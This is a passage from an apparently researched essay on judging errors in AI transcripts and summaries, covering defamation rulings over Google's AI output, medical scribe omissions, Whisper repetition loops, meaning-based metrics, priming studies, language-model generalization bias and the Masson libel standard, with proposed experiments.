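In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, an activist, had sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false claims of sexual assault and of a criminal conviction. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but the judge pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and Starbuck's case had not reached that stage. For the same reason, she postponed deciding what effect Google's warnings had.

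She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. Delaware also recognises "defamation per se", which is close to grading by content, because it treats some kinds of statement as so damaging that the plaintiff need not prove a specific financial loss.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. That figure may be a hallucination too. Google argued that the figure was unreliable, but the judge had to accept it as possible at this stage of the case.

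German courts have disagreed about who is responsible for such statements. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that confused a publishing house with unrelated companies and linked it to scams. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. The court replied that the overviews made statements that appeared in none of the linked pages, as TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains.

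The publishers sought an injunction. German law entitles companies to one when someone spreads false factual claims about them. The court also held that users' ability to follow the links and check made no difference, because the overview read as a complete answer and gave them no reason to check.

The Munich ruling is provisional, and So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as moving in the same direction, and says the Hamm case is going to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's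 own commercial statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

Most of these courts asked how a typical reader would understand the text in its setting, rather than judging the words alone or only their actual effects. AI evaluators could likewise ask how a typical ward nurse would understand a sentence. They would need to know that nurses will read it, but they could judge it before any nurse acts on it.

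### Harm that nobody records

The best reply from those who grade by content is that hardly anyone records the consequences. Burke and Schellmann note that consultations are confidential, so it is hard to know how AI transcripts affect patients. *AI Scribes in Health Care* describes scribes' effect on clinical outcomes as a major unexamined area. Wolf River could point to cancelled contracts, but a patient who gets the wrong treatment because of a missing sentence may never learn that it was missing. A lack of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that a scribe is safe.

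A false record can also cause harm years later. Suppose a scribe adds "drinks heavily" to a note about a sprained ankle. The doctor treats the ankle correctly, and a colleague grading the error would probably call it minor. Six years later, somebody reads the note when the patient applies for life insurance or for custody of her children. If the grading scheme had included a content category for false statements about a person's health, the colleague would have flagged the sentence on the first day, when the doctor could still remember the appointment.

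This is a good reason to screen for content, especially for a developer that cannot know where its transcripts will end up. It is a weaker reason for a hospital to use content to choose which errors to fix first. A list of alarming themes would miss "nil known", and no list would catch an omission, such as chest pain left out of the note.

### What would settle it

To compare the approaches, researchers would need to know which errors survive review and what happens to the patients. They could record a random sample of real consultations, with consent, and have independent doctors check both the draft and the signed note against each recording. Comparing the errors in the two versions would show how often clinicians catch each kind. Existing studies often examine only the draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for instance, physicians reported omissions,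 hallucinations and other faults in draft notes, but these reports don't show how many would remain in the final record.

One team would then grade the surviving errors from the words alone, and another would grade them with full knowledge of the setting. Neither team would know what had happened to the patients. If the first team's grades predicted later changes in treatment, repeated tests and injuries about as well as the second team's, hospitals could use the cheaper method. If most of the harm came from omissions and ordinary-looking entries, hospitals would need clinicians to do the grading.

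Researchers running such a study would be ethically obliged to correct any dangerous error they found, so they could not wait to see whether it hurt anyone and would have to rely partly on old records. The study would also have to be very large. At the invented rate of 5 allergy errors in 10,000 notes, finding 100 would take 200,000 notes. An easier start would be to plant errors in notes of simulated consultations and count how many the doctors catch.

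## Whether errors that keep the meaning still mislead readers

A doctor looking for planted errors might well overlook a sentence that was merely repeated. In one recording that Koenecke and colleagues ran through Whisper, a speaker said that Cinderella turned up at the ball in the prettiest of all dresses, with shoes, a handbag and a "head adornment". In April 2023, Whisper transcribed nearly all of this correctly, then added that "she turns up at the ball in her prettiest of all dresses". In May it instead added, "And she's wearing a pretty dress. And she's wearing a pretty."

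Neither version would mislead a reader about the story. Koenecke and colleagues say that such loops can preserve the original meaning, though they may confuse readers, and class them as second-order. The speaker used 21 words. Whisper added 15 in April and 11 in May, and both times wrote "her prettiest" where the speaker said "the prettiest", so the word error rates are 76% and 57%, compared with 25% for the added "not" that negated an alibi. The substitution of "her" arguably changes the meaning more than the repetition does, since Cinderella's best dress need not be the best at the ball.

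A reader can understand what a speaker meant and still be wrong about how the speaker said it or how much to trust the transcript. Someone who mistakes the Cinderella loop for the speaker's own words will think that the speaker rambled and that the transcript is accurate.

### A repetition that looks like a symptom

Like the invented mixing bowl, a loop could make a speaker with aphasia seem more impaired than she is. Suppose a speech therapist has a patient retell Cinderella before and after treatment and compares the transcripts. The May version breaks off at "a pretty", as if the speaker couldn't find the next word, and trouble finding words is typical of aphasia. The therapist might decide that the treatment had failed. Someone grading the transcript for meaning would find no error, because the story is intact, but the therapist is using it to assess the patient's speech.

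A therapist who thought to play the recording could tell whether the patient or Whisper had produced a repetition in the transcript. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier work on using speech recognisers to assess and treat aphasia, but such software might never check the recording, and a program that counted repetitions in the transcript could not tell which ones Whisper had added.

This is an argument rather than a finding. Koenecke and colleagues did not show the loops to clinicians or test their claim that invented quotations can permanently change a reader's impression of the speaker.

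A recogniser can mislead the therapist in the other direction by leaving out real hesitations, which makes a patient look more fluent than she is. For their study of British speech, Harrington and colleagues chose a recogniser whose developers claim "near perfect" detection of pauses filled with sounds such as "um". About 30% of the words or phrases it dropped were at points where the speaker hesitated, repeated something or broke off.

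### How often the meaning survives

The same study gives some idea of how many errors keep the meaning. Harrington and colleagues took about five minutes of speech from each of 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester. Each man wore his own microphone and chatted with a partner in a quiet room. CrisperWhisper, a variant of the speech recogniser Whisper, made 1,341 errors, which affected around 10% of the transcripts' content. Of these errors, 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions.

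The researchers judged whether each substitution kept the meaning, whether it made sense in context, and how much it sounded like the original. They found that 88.5% of substitutions did not keep the meaning, so the first share in this table is 11.5%. The other two shares are also calculated from their percentages.

| Effect of the substitution | Share of substitutions | Speaker's words | Machine transcript |
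|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the meaning | 11.5% | Something along those lines | Something on those lines |
| Changed the meaning and made no sense | 48% | You support Leicester | You sport less time |
| Changed the meaning but made sense | 40% | I did look at that | I didn't look at that |

About two-thirds of the last group, or 26.5% of all substitutions, also sounded like what the speaker had said. These errors look and sound right but change the meaning, and they are more than twice as common as substitutions that kept it.

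Readers can't easily tell substitutions that keep the meaning from those that change it. In the transcripts, "It's just where you live" became "It's just the way you live", and "When's he coming?" became "When did you come in?" Both wrong versions read naturally. About four in five of the substitutions that made sense in context had changed the meaning, so a reader who took the sensible parts of a transcript to be at worst a loose paraphrase would usually be wrong where the machine had substituted something.

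The 88.5% includes some small changes. Harrington and colleagues counted "I don't know that" in place of "I didn't know that", and point out that only the context can show whether the difference is significant. They had to judge each substitution yes or no, and describe the process as relatively subjective. The sample was also small and narrow, consisting of thirteen young men with non-standard accents, and the developers have since released a new version of the recogniser.

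The researchers did not systematically check whether deletions and insertions changed the meaning. Many seemed inconsequential, but one insertion turned "York" into "New York", and one deletion left out eleven seconds of speech. Even if every deletion and insertion had kept the meaning, just over half of all errors would still have changed it (88.5% of 59%).

Repetition of the Cinderella kind was rare. The only error resembling a hallucination was a fifteen-word utterance that the system transcribed twice. So an organisation that tolerated errors that keep the meaning would be accepting a minority of the substitutions, and somebody would first have to identify them.

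### What a meaning score measures

Judging errors by hand is slow, so researchers have developed automatic scores for how closely two texts match in meaning. SemDist compares whole transcripts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, as Frieske and Shi's test for hallucinations does. Each transcript's vector is often the average of its word vectors. BERTScore compares the texts word by word, using vectors that reflect each word's context.

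These scores usually match readers' opinions better than WER does. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (2021) reports this for SemDist on two sets of transcripts that users had rated for quality, one of about 71,000 and the other of about 36,000. In tests with French readers, *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) found that SemDist matched the readers' choice of transcript 88.8% or 78.8% of the time, depending on how much agreement among readers the test required. The corresponding figures for BERTScore were 83.7% and 75.7%.

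Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) ran an English version of those tests in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, recruiting 119 people to judge 1,000 pairs of machine transcripts. The participants saw the correct text and chose the version that better preserved its meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They agreed unanimously on only 48% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. On the unanimous pairs, WER gave the better score to the readers' choice 75% of the time. Character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, did so 86% of the time. No version of BERTScore did better than CER, and the best version of SemDist did better only by a margin that could be due to chance.

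CER's success is odd, because it counts letters, which are a poor guide to meaning. Turning "gonna" into "going to" takes five character changes and counts as two word errors. Turning "did" into "didn't" takes three character changes and counts as one word error. CER and WER therefore both penalise the harmless change more than the one that reverses the sentence's meaning. The most likely explanation for CER's success is that few of the readers' choices depended on a reversal of meaning. The recordings were audiobooks, and the participants could compare spellings with the correct text. *HATS* (2026), which describes the French tests, suggests repeating them using the recording instead of the written text, partly to see whether CER would still beat WER.

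Meaning scores also miss some errors. Koudounas and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentence pairs to test SHALLOW, whose semantic score should rise as the change in meaning grows.

| Correct text | Altered text | WER | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They joined us for dinner | They came over to eat with us | 120% | 17 |
| I went to the retirement party | I bent to the retirement party | 17% | 13 |
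| He painted the fence | He destroyed the fence | 25% | 66 |

Unlike WER, the score rightly singles out the destroyed fence. But it rates the nonsensical "bent" as slightly closer to the original than a good paraphrase is.

There is also no standard score below which a change is safe to ignore. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) points out that such scores are comparable only if the same language model produced them. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with readers varied with the model, the layer that supplied the vectors, and the averaging method. A better model might handle "bent" correctly, but whether a change matters also depends on what the reader will do with the text, and a program that compares two sentences doesn't have that information.

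### Checking against the recording

Reading a transcript may change what a careful reader hears when she checks it against the audio. Psychologists call this priming. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, demonstrated it with a 1994 emergency call from New Zealand in which David Bain reported finding his family dead. Years later, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he had misheard. The court kept those four seconds from the jury at Bain's 2009 retrial, and the jury acquitted him.

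Fraser and Kinoshita played an extract from the call to 50 students, first without any suggestion about the breathing. They then told the students that some people thought they heard a particular phrase, and played the extract again. Half the students were given the officer's phrase first and then "I can't breathe", which is more plausible but not necessarily right. The other half were given the phrases in the opposite order.

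| Phrase | Heard it with no suggestion | Accepted it once suggested |
|---|---|---|
| "I shot the prick" | Nobody | About half, in either order |
| "I can't breathe" | About a third | 84% if suggested first, 68% if suggested second |

At first, 19 students heard no words, but after one suggestion only seven still heard none. Confidence did not indicate accuracy. Nearly all the students who accepted the officer's phrase when it came first said they were confident, and all but one of them changed their minds when given the other phrase.

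In an earlier experiment, Fraser and others used the same call with 190 people and told them about the murders. Many continued to hear the officer's phrase after seeing evidence against it, and the phrase affected their verdicts. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, later tested a made-up phrase on a recording from another murder trial, where the court had admitted an inaccurate police transcript.

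Heavy breathing is much more ambiguous than a clear conversation, so these results may exaggerate the danger for ordinary transcripts. But Harrington and colleagues, who had good recordings and phonetic training, still missed several of the recogniser's errors in early rounds of checking. They also describe a pilot study in which fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was clear. Pronouns are easy to overlook and can matter a great deal. In Harrington and colleagues' own transcripts, 17 pronouns changed person in otherwise correct passages, as when "both of us" became "both of you".

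Few studies compare how well people notice different types of error. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people read short sentences aloud. They then listened once to a synthetic voice reading back the speech recogniser's transcript, and marked the errors on a screen that displayed the correct sentence. They located 62% of deletions, 49% of substitutions and 2% of insertions. At normal speed, 94% of them found the task easy.

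The deletions were probably easier to find than they would be in a medical note, because the missing words were on the screen. Readers can also reread a text, whereas these listeners could not replay the voice. The 2% is still a reason to worry about small additions. Anyone would notice the Cinderella loop, but someone who felt sure they had checked a long transcript properly could easily miss a stray "really" or "not".

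Captions leave readers even less time to check for errors. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (2017) therefore proposes a measure that weights each error by how much it hinders understanding for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers, and compares the measure with those readers' own ratings. The measure reflects whether readers can understand what the speaker meant, but it would not show whether the captions had made the speaker sound foolish.

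### From "was" to "is"

In a summary of research, an error can be as slight as a change of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for changes of wording that made a finding broader:

| Change | Original | Summary |
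|---|---|---|
| Past to present | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Specific result to general claim | Two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease |
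| Finding to advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients | The diet "should be considered" for them |

The coffee summary changes "did not", which describes the people in one trial, to "does not", which describes coffee drinkers in general, although the two seem to mean the same and many people would write it that way. The dulaglutide summary changes the meaning by dropping the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and by adding the word "safe". A doctor who relied on it could prescribe the drug to someone unlike the patients in the trial.

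The models differed greatly. These are the shares of 100 medical abstracts for which the summary contained a broad conclusion and the original did not:

| Model | Asked only to summarise | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the instruction backfires in the same way as telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. Their results date from March 2025 at the latest, and developers have since replaced all these models.

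Human experts summarized 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. When three of the models summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries.

The counts depend heavily on tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's full breakdown for four older models, the number of summaries with a newly broad conclusion exactly equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, for every model and instruction. Anyone who considers the choice between "was" and "is" a matter of style could therefore dismiss many of these cases. Moves from a specific result to a general claim would be harder to dismiss, and they were usually more common. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo made that move in 51 of 200 summaries and changed the tense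 in 41.

Peters and Chin-Yee call the broadening of claims in summaries "a subtle form of 'hallucination'". They accept that a broad claim is sometimes justified, and they did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They compared each summary's scope with that of the original, which is reasonable when the user has asked only for a summary. They did not test the summaries on readers, so the study shows that models broaden claims but not how often readers form a false belief as a result.

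### The case for tidying up

Most readers of meeting minutes don't want every "um", and few would object if "they was" became "they were". Von Neumann and colleagues consider missing fillers unimportant for most purposes, and add that different uses call for different measures. In live captions, for instance, naming the wrong speaker matters less because viewers can often see who is talking. Even Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that general statements in the present tense can make science easier to follow.

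On this view, the purpose of the text decides what counts as an error. Harrington and colleagues agree in the case of hesitations, which can be left out of a readable record but not out of a strictly verbatim one. This seems right, and it means the same transcript could be good enough for a committee but unfit for a speech clinic.

But a recogniser that tidies speech sometimes changes the speaker's meaning. One of the men in the study broke off twice while saying "I don't know- pop culture is-". The system wrote "I don't know what pop culture is", which turns two unfinished thoughts into a statement that he doesn't know what pop culture is. Another man, in whose dialect "I were" is normal, said "I were like- just messing about". The system wrote "I don't like just messing about", whereas a human editor would have corrected the grammar and kept the meaning.

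Readers also need to know that the text has been tidied, so a company could state at the top of its transcripts that they leave out hesitations and standardise grammar. The committee could still use the transcripts as before, and the speech therapist would know to ask for the recording.

### What counts as a change of meaning in a libel case

Journalists tidied quotations long before machines did, and libel courts have had to decide how much journalists may change them. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile by Janet Malcolm whose quotations included words that did not appear in more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

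Masson argued that a journalist who knowingly changes anything beyond grammar or syntax has published a falsehood. The Court rejected this, reasoning that anyone who turns speech into print has to add punctuation and make rambling comments intelligible, and that courts have no workable way to separate such edits from other changes except by what the words convey to a reasonable reader. It held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning". It also cited an older test of whether the statement has "a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth.

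The Court applied this test to six passages. On tape, Masson said that two senior colleagues had regarded him as "a private asset but a public liability". The article quoted him as saying that he was "like an intellectual gigolo". The lower courts thought the substance was the same, but the Supreme Court found a material difference. It found no such difference in one passage, about a name Masson had adopted. On tape, he said that he "just liked it", and the article quoted him as saying that "it sounded better".

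The ruling defines meaning broadly to include "any meaning conveyed by the manner or fact of expression", because a person's choice of words can reveal arrogance or dishonesty whether or not the statement is true. If evaluators of transcripts adopted that definition, the Cinderella loop might no longer count as preserving the meaning, because it could give a false impression of the speaker even though it describes the dress correctly.

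The test has limits as a model for AI. It protects reputations, so it would not cover a wrong dose in a patient's notes unless the error made someone look bad. It also depends on what the writer knew. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury eventually found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel. An evaluator can use the part of the test about an error's effect on the reader without considering what the writer knew.

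### One passage in four versions

The effect on the reader's mind is something researchers could measure. They could record people retelling a story, make four versions of each transcript, and give each participant one version at random:

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Clean | The speaker's exact words |
| Looped | The same, with one sentence repeated |
| Paraphrased | The same facts in other words |
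| Altered | One fact changed, in natural language |

Participants would answer questions about the story, then rate the speaker's fluency, intelligence and health. To measure trust, the researchers could ask participants how likely the speaker was to have said each sentence word for word, and whether they would want to hear the recording before relying on the text.

Lower trust would not always be bad, since a reader who sees a loop and becomes suspicious of the transcript has learned something true about it. It would be worrying if a loop made readers doubt the correct sentences around it, or if they trusted an altered version as much as the clean one.

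The study should include some speakers who actually repeated themselves, to test whether readers can tell a person's repetition from a machine's. Telling half the participants that software produced the transcript would show whether a simple warning helps. At least one group should be speech therapists reading transcripts of people with aphasia, because the argument about symptoms depends on how therapists would react.

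The experiment would be affordable. Suppose 20% of readers judged the speaker impaired after reading the clean version and 30% did so after the looped one. About 290 readers per version, or fewer than 1,200 for all four, would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If the loop changed neither the answers about the story nor the ratings of the speaker, developers could treat it as a nuisance. If readers understood the story perfectly but still thought worse of the speaker, a clinic would have good reason to remove loops before anyone used the transcript for a diagnosis.
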